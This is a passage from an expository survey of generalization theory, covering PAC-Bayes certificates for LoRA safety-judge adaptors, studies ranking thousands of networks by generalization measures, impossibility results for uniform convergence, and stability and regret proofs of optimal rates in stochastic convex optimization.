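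The optimized PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with test-set bounds that use the Chernoff inequality, the counterpart of the binary-KL form for a fixed predictor. But the sharpest test-set bound, which computes the exact binomial probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors, still gave better guarantees. For one error on ten held-out examples, it bounds the error rate at 39% with 95% confidence, while the Chernoff bound gives 45%. PAC-Bayes proofs rely on exponential moments, as the Chernoff bound does, and there is no equally exact PAC-Bayes bound.

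Foong and colleagues also proved a limit on how tight the average bound can be within the general family that contains the binary-KL and Catoni forms. When the posterior equals the prior, this limit is the same as the Chernoff test-set bound, so no choice from that family can close the gap to the binomial bound.

Lamb and colleagues use real benchmarks to argue for training on all the data. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples and compared the resulting test-set bounds with their certificates. When they held out very few examples, the certificate was tighter by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test-set bound became tighter when they held out about 10% of the examples on those two benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis.

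Holding out 10% of Egida gives a test set of only 79 examples, but it can be used to bound the error of any judge, including the more accurate ones whose PAC-Bayes bounds are vacuous. If an ordinary LoRA judge trained on the other 713 examples erred on 10% of the 79, its test-set bound would be about 20%, whereas the best PAC-Bayes bound on Egida is 36%. PAC-Bayes allows training on every example, but this advantage is small here because a non-vacuous bound requires an adaptor that fits the data less well.

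Another advantage of PAC-Bayes bounds is that they loosen only slightly when a user compares many settings. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that comparing even 42 million combinations of settings would barely change their certificates. Test-set bounds loosen almost as little, because the union bound again adds only the logarithm of the number of candidates. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks on 10,000 test images raises the bound for a network with 1.4% error from 1.7% to 2.0%.

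Choosing a model by its certificate can also lead to a worse predictor. Lamb and colleagues selected among nine versions of a LoRA-GT adaptor for the smallest Llama Guard judge, once by the lowest certificate and once by the error on a 10% validation set. On Egida, selecting by certificate gave the shortest adaptor, with a bound of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%. Selecting by validation error gave a longer one, with a bound of 56.8% but a test error of 16.8%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the test errors were close, at 21.7% for selection by certificate and 20.9% for selection by validation error.

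## Do the bounds explain why some networks generalize better?

Bounds can be fairly close to networks' true errors and still rank the networks in the wrong order. For example, Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST network with three hidden layers made fewer test errors than the one with a single hidden layer but had a higher bound. In large comparisons, PAC-Bayes measures rank networks better than chance on average, but every measure tested has failed completely for at least one type of change to the network or its training.

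A tight bound alone explains little about why some networks generalize better. An ordinary test-set bound, for example, depends only on the error rate and the number of test examples. Lamb and colleagues computed test-set bounds for adaptors whose description lengths differed by a factor of about 1,000, and adaptors with similar error rates had similar bounds. The surrogate method of Bazinet and colleagues has the same limitation, because its certificate does not take the complexity of the original network into account.

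*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) argues that a useful theory has to lie between two extremes. One is a VC bound, which uses almost no information about the trained network and wrongly predicts the effects of width and depth. The other is a test-set bound, which is accurate for one network but doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed the settings and trained another.

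### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three possible values each. The settings were batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimizer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Including repeat runs and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped every run at about the same training loss because differences in that loss would themselves predict the generalization gap.

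They then tested more than 40 *generalization measures*, quantities computed from a trained network that are meant to rise and fall with its generalization gap. Many were complexity terms from known bounds. The PAC-Bayes measure is essentially the size of the weight vector divided by the largest noise level that keeps the training error at or below 10%. A related sharpness measure uses the most damaging perturbation of a given size instead of random noise.

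Kendall's rank correlation compares the networks in pairs. It is 1 if the network with the larger gap always has the higher measure, −1 if it always has the lower one, and 0 if the gap and the measure are unrelated. A measure can score well for a trivial reason: in this collection, one that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this version.

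| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, perturbations scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to each weight | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The PAC-Bayes measure ranked about 65% of all pairs of networks correctly. The spectral bound, which multiplies together the maximum amount each layer can stretch its input, ranked only 23% correctly, which is worse than chance. When only one setting changed, the best sharpness measure ranked networks about as well as an estimate of the generalization gap that is accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

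The sharpness bound is always looser than the PAC-Bayes bound, because the worst perturbation does at least as much damage as a random one. The sharpness bound still ranked the networks better. The PAC-Bayes measure's ranking score ranged from 0.71 for changes in the learning rate to slightly below zero for changes in dropout and width.

A measure can score highly without capturing the cause of good generalization. For example, a higher learning rate might lower both the sharpness and the gap without the sharpness affecting the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these cases by calculating how much a measure's ranking reduces uncertainty about the ranking of gaps once up to two settings are known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty and the PAC-Bayes measure about 2%. They called their analysis only a small step towards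 finding causes.

### Failures hidden by averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to averaging because it can hide the cases where a theory predicts the reverse of a change's actual effect. They varied width, depth, learning rate, training-set size and dataset, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number images. Each test case compared two groups of networks that differed in one setting. They trained ten networks per group, each with a different random seed, and recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger generalization gap.

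They made about 1.6 million comparisons of this kind for 24 measures. Every measure was wrong for all the random seeds in at least one case. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, though some based on the size of the weights rose when the generalization gap fell. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth went from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

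Random variation is a serious problem in these experiments. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths, only 328 had a difference in generalization that could be distinguished from noise. Jiang and colleagues hadn't removed the other comparisons, so some of the low scores for width may reflect differences too small to measure.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found a different failure when they trained the same ResNet-50 architecture with the same settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The test errors differed clearly, but the PAC-Bayes measure was nearly the same on all three datasets. Measures of this type also typically failed to respond when the researchers corrupted some of the labels. But these measures were less sensitive to training settings than the *path norm*, which combines the weights along every route through the network. At the smallest sample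 size on Fashion-MNIST, switching the optimizer cut the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 but had little effect on the test error.

Some measures can change even when the predictor doesn't. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, whose predictions stay the same when all its weights double. A bound based on the norm of the weights may still predict the error of classifiers trained in the usual way, because the data and the training method together determine that norm. Zhang and Louis prove that, for networks whose predictions don't depend on the overall scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce identical predictors at every step while the weights differ in size by orders of magnitude.

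Göring and colleagues disrupted the grouping of images by class in a network's last hidden layer, and the network stopped generalizing although it still fitted every training example. This intervention is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but they measured the grouping by how well a nearest-neighbour classifier labels held-out images, which is itself a form of generalization. The experiment shows where in the network the property is, but not why training produces it. They also found that the learned representation tolerates noise in the weights much better than the final linear layer does, which may be one reason bounds for noisy weights are loose.

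### When uniform convergence fails

A ranking study can refute the claim that a measure always works by finding one consistently reversed ranking, but it can't show that no better measure exists. An impossibility theorem can rule out a whole family of bounds, including ones nobody has proposed yet, but it may apply only to a problem constructed for the proof.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST with a batch size of one, stopping when the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while two published bounds, one of them derived from PAC-Bayes theory, grew as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the error by about 70% and make the bounds more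 than six times as large.

This happened because the weights moved further from their initial values when there were more examples to fit. The distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4, where n is the number of training examples. In a PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed noise level and a prior centred at the initialization, the KL divergence would then grow at least as fast as n^0.8. The square-root complexity term would shrink no faster than n^(−0.1), so halving it would take at least 1,000 times as much data. The two published bounds behaved better with larger batches, so they don't grow in every setting.

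Both bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, which limits the difference between population risk and empirical risk for a whole set of predictors at once. Shrinking the set to only the predictors that training produces could tighten such a bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem where even this fails.

Each input has a signal part, which reveals whether its label y is +1 or −1, and D coordinates of random noise, where D is much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each example. After training, the signal contributes 4y to the classifier's output on any input. The noise in a new input contributes almost nothing, because it is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the training data. The noise in a training input, however, contributes about 32y, because training added that noise vector to the weights. The classifier labels all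 the training examples and nearly all new inputs correctly.

If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example and the labels stay the same, the noise contributes −32y. The output is then about −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. But the noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was just as likely as the original.

A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of samples, here up to a quarter, but the excluded samples must be the same for every predictor. Some sample and its mirror image therefore both remain. The predictor learned from the first has a population risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the second, so the uniform bound must be close to 1. More precisely, if D is at least a constant times both n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε), the true gap is at most ε, while the tightest uniform bound is at least 1 − ε.

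They found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different sizes. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n, but when they moved each training point to the opposite sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

In these examples, a good predictor has high empirical risk on the reversed sample. This doesn't matter for an upper bound on the population risk, so the argument applies only to bounds that limit the difference between empirical and population risk in both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds usually appear in a one-sided form, but the binary KL divergence they are based on is large whenever the two risks are far apart in either direction.

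Nagarajan and Kolter prove that their argument applies to two common ways of converting a PAC-Bayes bound into a guarantee for a single network. If the conversion adds the absolute changes in risk caused by the noise, the guarantee in the linear example is at least about 22%, even when the true gap is negligible. If it uses margins, the guarantee is close to 100%. They call both guarantees nearly vacuous, although the proof shows this only for the margin-based guarantee.

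The theorem doesn't apply to bounds on the noisy or compressed network itself, which include most of the certificates in the previous section. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. The theorem also assumes one prior for all samples, so as stated it doesn't cover priors learned from part of the data. Nagarajan and Kolter object that a bound on a modified network doesn't fully explain why the original generalizes.

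*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies that the modified network can be one part of the explanation. It uses the surrogate decomposition described earlier and applies uniform convergence to the surrogate's gap. In the linear example, the classifier without noise weights makes no errors and agrees with the original on nearly all new inputs, so the original's error must also be small. Showing that they agree requires knowing how the noise is distributed.

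Their main example is linear regression with more parameters than observations, where the predictor fits even the random noise in the labels. They prove that applying uniform convergence directly fails there too. They instead use a surrogate, the predictor that the same method would learn from noise-free labels. Nobody could compute this surrogate, but its gap is uniformly small under known conditions on the inputs. (They strengthened these conditions after Alexander Tsigler found an error.) They therefore accept the theorem and apply uniform convergence only to the surrogate.

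### No bound is tight for every problem

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether any formula could estimate the population risk accurately in all cases. Their first main theorem covers formulas that use only the training sample, the learned predictor and the class it comes from. If the class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, no such formula can always be accurate to within about 1/8, even if some predictor in the class labels every input correctly.

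Suppose the class can label d equally likely inputs in every possible way, and a predictor h fits the sample. If h is the true labelling, its population risk is zero. If an algorithm instead picked h at random from all the predictors that fit the sample, h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs and its risk is at least about 1/4. The sample and the predictor look the same in both cases, so any estimate based on them must be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of the two. The theorem shows that such errors occur about half the time.

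A formula that also uses the training algorithm could do better. For instance, it could account for an algorithm that always returns the same predictor. The second main result is a trade-off that limits these formulas. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate it with parity functions. A parity function indicates whether a fixed subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two of them disagree on half of all inputs, so a learned parity function is either perfect or no better than guessing.

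An algorithm that fits a sample with fewer examples than input bits, and favours a particular family of parity functions, does well when the true function belongs to that family. But any formula that estimates the algorithm's risk will, for some parity functions, be off by at least 0.25 with a probability of at least 14%. In a version with 11 labels, the estimate is off by about 0.45 with a probability of at least 40%. Neural networks can represent parity functions, and SGD provably learns some of them with specially designed architectures.

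Gastpar and colleagues think that the first theorem covers PAC-Bayes flatness measures, but acknowledge that others may disagree. The two theorems rule out a bound that is tight for every problem, but they don't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues therefore want anyone who proposes a bound for large networks to state the data distributions or algorithms for which it should be tight.

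### What the prior has to supply

In a PAC-Bayes bound, such an assumption can enter through the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most standard forms of the bound, the best value any posterior can achieve depends only on how the training risk is distributed under the prior. This is because a posterior that changes the relative weights of two predictors with the same training risk increases its divergence from the prior without lowering the average risk.

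If one in a million predictors drawn from the prior fits the sample perfectly and the rest predict at random, the best bound is the same whether the network is small or huge and whether the labels are real or random. A bound can therefore be lower for real labels only if the prior already favours predictors that can fit them. The theorem does not cover bounds that also use the variance of the losses.

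They then calculate that, with 60,000 examples and 96.5% confidence, guaranteeing an error of 1.5% requires the prior to put at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its probability on predictors with a training error of at most about 1.65%. Even a prior that could already sort MNIST into 20 groups, each containing images of only one digit, would put too little probability on such predictors if it labelled the groups at random, only about 10⁻²⁰.

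These figures depend on the simplest version of Catoni's bound, which is loose near zero error. With the binary-KL form, a probability of 10⁻²⁰ on perfect predictors adds only 46 nats, and the same 20-group prior would guarantee an error below 0.1%. The general theorem still holds for this form, but it requires much less of the prior than their example suggests.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also doubt that deep networks have a natural prior that meets this requirement. With standard random weights, the outputs of very wide and deep networks hardly depend on the input. A prior trained on part of the data avoids this problem, but in 13 of the 14 published cases they checked, a test-set bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate. They accept that a prior favouring compressible networks can give good bounds without using the data, but they credit compression rather than PAC-Bayes theory.

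Lamb and colleagues defend the PAC-Bayes approach by arguing that their bounds, unlike test-set bounds, vary with how far an adaptor can be compressed. This variation is not enough to explain why some networks generalize better, since their ordinary LoRA adaptors had vacuous bounds but made fewer test errors than the compressed ones.

Zhang and Louis offer evidence that random weights can be an informative prior. They used a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training sample, the kind of quantity that Picard-Weibel and colleagues identify as decisive. For ResNet-50, the bound was close to the test error and ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly. It also rose steadily as they corrupted more labels in a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST. But they calculated it with a Gaussian-process approximation, which leaves out how networks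 learn new features during training. The bound also doesn't depend on the optimizer or the learning rate, so it can't explain why one way of training a network generalizes better than another.

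## What error rate does gradient training achieve in convex problems?

In convex problems, the best excess risk that any algorithm can guarantee shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, regardless of the number of weights. This rate gives a fixed standard for judging bounds, which is missing for a neural network trained on photographs because nobody knows the lowest error rate that an algorithm could guarantee. Full-batch gradient descent and one-pass SGD both reach the 1/√n rate with suitable step sizes, and the proofs use no PAC-Bayes bound.

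### Stochastic convex optimization

A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, gives an equivalent condition, that the function never falls below any of its tangents:

f(v) ≥ f(w) + ⟨g, v − w⟩.

Here g is the gradient at w, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. At a kink, several vectors g satisfy the condition, and an algorithm may use any of them as its gradient. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if it changes by at most L per unit of distance, so its gradients have length at most L. For example, the absolute error of a linear predictor is convex in the weights, and 1-Lipschitz if every input vector has length at most 1.

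The gradient of a convex function at one point gives information about the whole function. Without convexity, finding a near-minimum can be impractical even when the function is Lipschitz. Chewi cites a theorem for functions on a d-dimensional unit cube whose values at any two points differ by at most L times the largest difference in any coordinate. To get within ε of the minimum, a deterministic algorithm that can only evaluate the function may need (L/(2ε))^d evaluations. With L = 1, ε = 0.05 and d = 10, that is 10 billion evaluations.

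In *stochastic convex optimization* (SCO), the algorithm uses n independent examples to choose weights w with a low population risk. The loss on every example is convex and L-Lipschitz in w, and the weights must stay in a convex set inside a ball of radius R. If a gradient step leaves the set, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest point in it. R now denotes a radius, so F(w) denotes the population risk. The excess risk is F(w) − F(w*), where w* minimizes F.

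The *minimax rate* is the fastest decay of worst-case excess risk that any algorithm can guarantee. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin showed in 1983 that for SCO this rate is LR/√n, up to a constant.

A coin-tossing problem shows that no algorithm can achieve a better rate than LR/√n. Let w be a number between −R and R, let each example z be a coin toss recorded as +1 or −1, and let the loss be −Lzw. The best choice of w is R if +1 is the likelier outcome and −R if −1 is. Suppose the likelier outcome has probability 1/2 + 1/(4√n). No algorithm can reliably identify it from n tosses, and choosing the wrong endpoint gives an excess risk of LR/√n. Any algorithm therefore has an average excess risk of at least about LR/(4√n) for at least one of the two possible coins.

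### Why uniform convergence gives a worse rate

In stochastic convex optimization, a uniform convergence bound has to cover every weight vector in the ball. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan first showed that uniform convergence can fail even when learning is possible, using a problem whose dimension is exponential in the sample size n. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduced the dimension to a multiple of n.

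Feldman starts with at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors in d dimensions, no two of which have an inner product above 1/2. Each example is a random subset V of these directions, which includes each direction with probability 1/2. The loss is

max{1/2, the largest inner product of w with a direction in V}.

If w is one of the directions, its loss is 1 on examples that contain it and 1/2 on the rest, so its population risk is 3/4. The origin has a loss of 1/2 on every example, which is the best possible.

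With 10,000 examples and 60,000 dimensions, the chance that some direction appears in none of the examples is at least 63%. That direction has the lowest possible empirical risk, 1/2, but an excess risk of 1/4. An algorithm that minimizes the empirical risk could return either that direction or the origin.

The same problem shows how large the gap can be across the whole ball. For a single direction, the fraction of examples that contain it typically differs from one half by about 1/√n. The probability of a deviation of size ε falls exponentially in nε², but the number of directions grows exponentially in d, so the largest deviation is of order √(d/n). Ignoring constants, the largest deviation with a million examples and 1,000 dimensions is about 0.03, while the minimax rate is 0.001. The uniform bound is useless once d exceeds n.

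Minimizing the empirical risk works somewhat better than this bound suggests. *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2023) proved that the worst minimizer has excess risk of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This risk still depends on the dimension d, so an explanation of the 1/√n rate has to use what the particular algorithm does.

### Full-batch gradient descent: a proof by stability

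An algorithm has *uniform stability* γ if replacing one training example changes the loss of its output, on any example, by at most γ. Its average generalization gap is then at most γ. To see why, suppose the algorithm produces weights w from a sample containing z, and weights w′ from the same sample with z replaced by a fresh example z′. The loss f(w, z) equals f(w′, z′) on average, because both are losses on a training example. The average gap is therefore the average of f(w, z′) − f(w′, z′), which is at most γ.

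Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, found γ for gradient descent on losses with kinks. Run T steps of size η from the same starting point on two samples that differ in one example, and let Δ_t be the distance between the two weight vectors after t steps. Expanding the square of the new distance gives

Δ²_{t+1} ≤ Δ²_t + 4L²η² + (4Lη/n)Δ_t.

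The 4L²η² term appears because two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L. The (4Lη/n)Δ_t term comes from the replaced example, which changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n. The expansion also contains the inner product of w − v with the difference between one empirical risk's gradients at w and v. Convexity makes this product non-negative, and it enters with a minus sign, so we can drop it.

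Solving the recurrence gives a final distance of at most 2Lη√T + 4LηT/n. Multiplying by L turns distance into loss. Bassily and colleagues use a slightly larger constant, which gives

average gap ≤ 4L²√T·η + 4L²Tη/n.

The √T term exists because of kinks in the loss. For the loss |w|, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the weights 0.001 and −0.001 across zero to −0.099 and 0.099, almost 100 times as far apart. With a smooth loss, whose gradient changes gradually, small enough steps never push two weight vectors further apart. Hardt, Recht and Singer used this fact in 2016 to prove stability without the √T term.

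The gap is only part of the excess risk. We must also add the *optimization error*, the amount by which the output's empirical risk exceeds the lowest possible one. If gradient descent starts at the centre of the ball and returns the average of its weights, the standard analysis limits this error to R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2. Nothing else needs adding, because the lowest empirical risk is on average no higher than F(w*), the lowest population risk. Altogether,

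average excess risk ≤ 4L²√T·η + 4L²Tη/n + R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

Set L = R = 1, T = n² and η = n^(−3/2). With n = 10,000 examples, that means 100 million steps of size 0.000001, and the bound is

0.04 + 0.04 + 0.005 + 0.0000005 ≈ 0.085.

For general n, these settings give a bound of about 8.5/√n, which is the minimax rate up to a constant. A step size four times smaller lowers the bound to 0.04. Haghifam and colleagues use the final weights instead of the average, which multiplies the last term by ln T + 2 but leaves the total at 0.085. The rate also holds for more than n² steps if the step size η shrinks so that ηT stays at √n.

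With T = n steps and the usual step size of η = 1/√n, the bound is about 4, which is vacuous. This reflects the algorithm and not just the proof. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) and later Livni (2024) constructed problems where the excess risk of gradient descent is at least a constant times η√T + 1/(ηT). The best step size makes this lower bound proportional to T^(−1/4), which falls to 1/√n only when T is about n².

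Stability also gives high-probability guarantees. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times [γ·ln(n)·ln(n/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)]. When γ is of order 1/√n, this bound differs from the average bound only by logarithmic factors.

### One-pass SGD: a proof by regret

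With n examples, full-batch gradient descent needs n² steps, each of which computes n gradients, for a total of a trillion gradients when n is 10,000. One-pass SGD achieves the same error rate with 10,000 gradients, and its proof is shorter.

Let w_t be the weights just before SGD uses example z_t, and let g_t be the gradient of the loss on z_t at w_t. After a step of size η,

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ + η²L².

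By convexity, ⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ is at least f(w_t, z_t) − f(w*, z_t). Substituting this and adding up the n steps cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

Σ [f(w_t, z_t) − f(w*, z_t)] ≤ R²/(2η) + ηnL²/2.

The left side is the *regret*, the total loss of the changing weights minus the total loss of the fixed weights w* on the same examples. This inequality holds for any sequence of examples, random or not.

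Randomness enters only once. The weights w_t depend on earlier examples but not on z_t, so the average of f(w_t, z_t) is the average population risk of w_t. The average excess risk along the path is therefore at most the average regret divided by n. By Jensen's inequality, this also holds for the average of the weights, w̄, a step that *Fast Minimization of Expected Logarithmic Loss via Stochastic Dual Averaging* (2023) states for any online learning algorithm. Hence

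E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ R²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2.

With η = R/(L√n), the right side is LR/√n, or 0.01 for L = R = 1 and 10,000 examples. This is within a factor of about four of the lower limit from the coin-tossing problem. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a high-probability version.

This argument uses each example to test the current weights before SGD trains on it. It does not involve the generalization gap, because it does not use the final weights' training error. It holds only for the first pass, because SGD reuses examples after that.

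### A small excess risk with a large gap

Leaving out the generalization gap is essential. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2023) constructed a convex problem where one-pass SGD with a step size of order 1/√n has an excess risk of order 1/√n, but its generalization gap does not shrink as n grows. The gap persists because SGD does poorly on the examples it trained on, even though it does well on new data.

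In their problem, each example is a very long list of bits, only a small fraction of which are ones. The main part of the loss is the norm of the weight vector, counting only the positions where the example has a one. The list is so long that, at any step t, some positions have had a one in every example so far and will have a zero in every later one. A second part of the loss stores information about past examples in extra weights, and its gradient makes SGD change the weight at one of those positions by η. This change raises the loss on the examples already used, and no later example corrects it.

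By the end, SGD has changed n weights, and the first example has a one at nearly all of those positions. If η = 1/√n, a simplified calculation gives an average training loss of about 2/3. A new example is very unlikely to have a one at any of those positions, so the population risk is close to zero. The generalization gap is then about −2/3 and the optimization error about +2/3, so they cancel in the excess risk.

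No bound on the generalization gap can recover the optimal rate for this algorithm. A two-sided bound must be at least as large as the true gap, which stays constant as n grows. A one-sided PAC-Bayes bound cannot fall below the empirical risk, which is too high by a constant amount. Stability bounds and uniform convergence fail for the same reason. Only an estimate that captured the large negative gap could recover the optimal rate.

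Koren and colleagues needed a dimension exponential in n. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced it to about n ln n. When η = 1/√n, their proof guarantees an excess training error of only 1/365, but this bound doesn't shrink with more data.

The effect depends on how SGD chooses its examples. Koren and colleagues also proved that if each step draws an example at random from the whole sample, so that some examples repeat and others never appear, suitably averaged weights have an excess risk and a gap that are both of order 1/√n. The stability proof gives the same result for full-batch gradient descent with small steps, which makes that algorithm a fairer test of PAC-Bayes bounds, because a tight enough bound on its gap would give the optimal rate.

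### Overfitting on the second pass

Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved that a second pass over the data can undo what SGD gained in the first. With a step size of order 1/√n, the excess risk can rise from order 1/√n after one pass to a constant after two.

Their construction adapts Feldman's random subsets of directions. During the first pass, the part of the weights that determines the predictions stays at zero while another part records the examples. Once the weights encode the whole sample, the gradients in the second pass can point SGD towards a direction that appears in no training example but in half of all new examples. This can't happen in the first pass, because finding such a direction requires examples that SGD hasn't processed yet.

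They show that with between 2 and n passes, the worst-case excess risk is of order η√T + 1/(ηT), where T is the total number of steps. The table shows this rate for 10,000 examples, with L = R = 1 and constants ignored.

| Passes | Step size | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0006 (best) | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.00003 (best) | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 (best) | 0.01 |

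A smaller step size can limit the damage from a planned second pass, but SGD then needs about n passes to get back to the rate that a single pass achieves. Drawing examples at random from the sample only delays the problem. After about n ln n steps, or 92,000 here, SGD has probably seen every example, and the same rate applies. How the risk grows during the second pass is still open.

### When every minimizer overfits

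In Feldman's problem, the origin minimizes the empirical risk and generalizes perfectly. Feldman therefore asked whether a problem of similar dimension could have a unique minimizer that overfits. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs one with 6n dimensions. With probability at least one half, every weight vector whose empirical risk is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum has a constant excess risk.

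The construction divides the weights into a "message" part and a "code" part. Each training example pulls the message part in its own direction, so at the minimum the message part encodes which examples are in the sample. Another convex term links the two parts and lowers the loss when the code part points in a direction that doesn't raise the loss on any training example but does raise it on at least half of new ones. A little curvature in the loss makes the minimizer unique and keeps all near-minimizers close to it.

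The learning problem isn't hard, since one-pass SGD still achieves the 1/√n rate. Minimizing the empirical risk plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ of order 1/√n, also achieves this rate because the penalty makes the minimizer stable. Both methods do so without fitting the sample as closely as possible.

Gradient descent, by contrast, fits the sample more closely as training continues. Its optimization error is about 1/(ηT) when the steps are small, so once ηT reaches about n^(3/2), it returns one of the near-minimizers that overfit. Burla and Livni also prove that overfitting starts earlier, with worst-case excess risk at least of order √(ηT/n^(3/2)) whenever ηT exceeds √n. The table compares this lower bound with the upper bound from stability for 10,000 examples, again ignoring constants and assuming steps small enough that the η√T term is negligible.

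| ηT | Lower limit on worst-case excess risk | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

At ηT = 10, the weights may not have moved far enough to fit the data. The optimal rate requires ηT to be about √n, which is 100 for n = 10,000, and training longer than that makes the guarantee worse. The true rate is unknown when ηT is between √n and n^(3/2). It is also unknown whether the weight vectors with empirical risk within ε of the minimum can all fail to generalize when ε is between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2). When ε is n^(−1/2), some of them always generalize.

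These worst-case results rely on losses with kinks. For smooth convex losses, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) proves that SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, can keep the optimal 1/√n rate over any number of passes if the step size shrinks appropriately. The rate improves to 1/n if the lowest population risk is below 1/n.

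Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2025), in *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that long training can make both gradient descent and SGD overfit, even when the loss is smooth, if no single weight vector minimizes the loss on every example. If such a vector exists, the existing upper bounds still get worse with long training, but Zhang and colleagues conjecture that better proofs could remove this effect.

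## Why do standard PAC-Bayes bounds miss that rate?

In some convex problems, the final weights of gradient descent contain enough information to identify almost every training example, even though the generalization gap shrinks at the optimal rate. Standard PAC-Bayes and mutual information bounds increase with all the information the weights contain about the training sample, so they stay above a constant however large the sample is. Haghifam and colleagues proved this for full-batch gradient descent, and later work proved similar limits for every algorithm that learns at the optimal rate.

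### How much information the bounds allow

The mutual information bounds in earlier sections assume a loss between 0 and 1. For convex L-Lipschitz losses on a ball of radius R, Haghifam and colleagues prove that

average gap ≤ LR√(2·I(W;S)/n) and average gap ≤ LR√(8·CMI/n).

The optimal rate is LR/√n. A PAC-Bayes bound matches it only if the information stays below a fixed number of nats as n grows, so the algorithm's output can reveal a few examples but not a fixed fraction of the sample.

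These inequalities can be fairly tight. In the earlier coin-tossing problem with a fair coin, an algorithm that returns R if most examples are +1 and −R otherwise has only two possible outputs. Its output therefore carries at most ln 2 nats of information about the sample, and the first bound is at most 1.18·LR/√n. The true average gap is about 0.80·LR/√n. If the bounds are far too large on another problem, the cause is the amount of information the algorithm's output carries about the sample.

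### Weights that list the training examples

The paper's simpler construction uses d = 2n² coordinates. Each example z has a one in a single coordinate, chosen uniformly at random, and zeros elsewhere. The loss is −⟨w, z⟩, which is minus the weight at that coordinate, and the weights must stay in a ball of radius 1. Here L = R = 1.

The gradient of the empirical risk is minus the average training example at every point, so gradient descent moves from the origin straight towards that average. If the n examples are all different, their average has length 1/√n. After n² steps of size n^(−3/2), the weights just reach the edge of the ball, where they equal 1/√n at each training example's coordinate and zero elsewhere.

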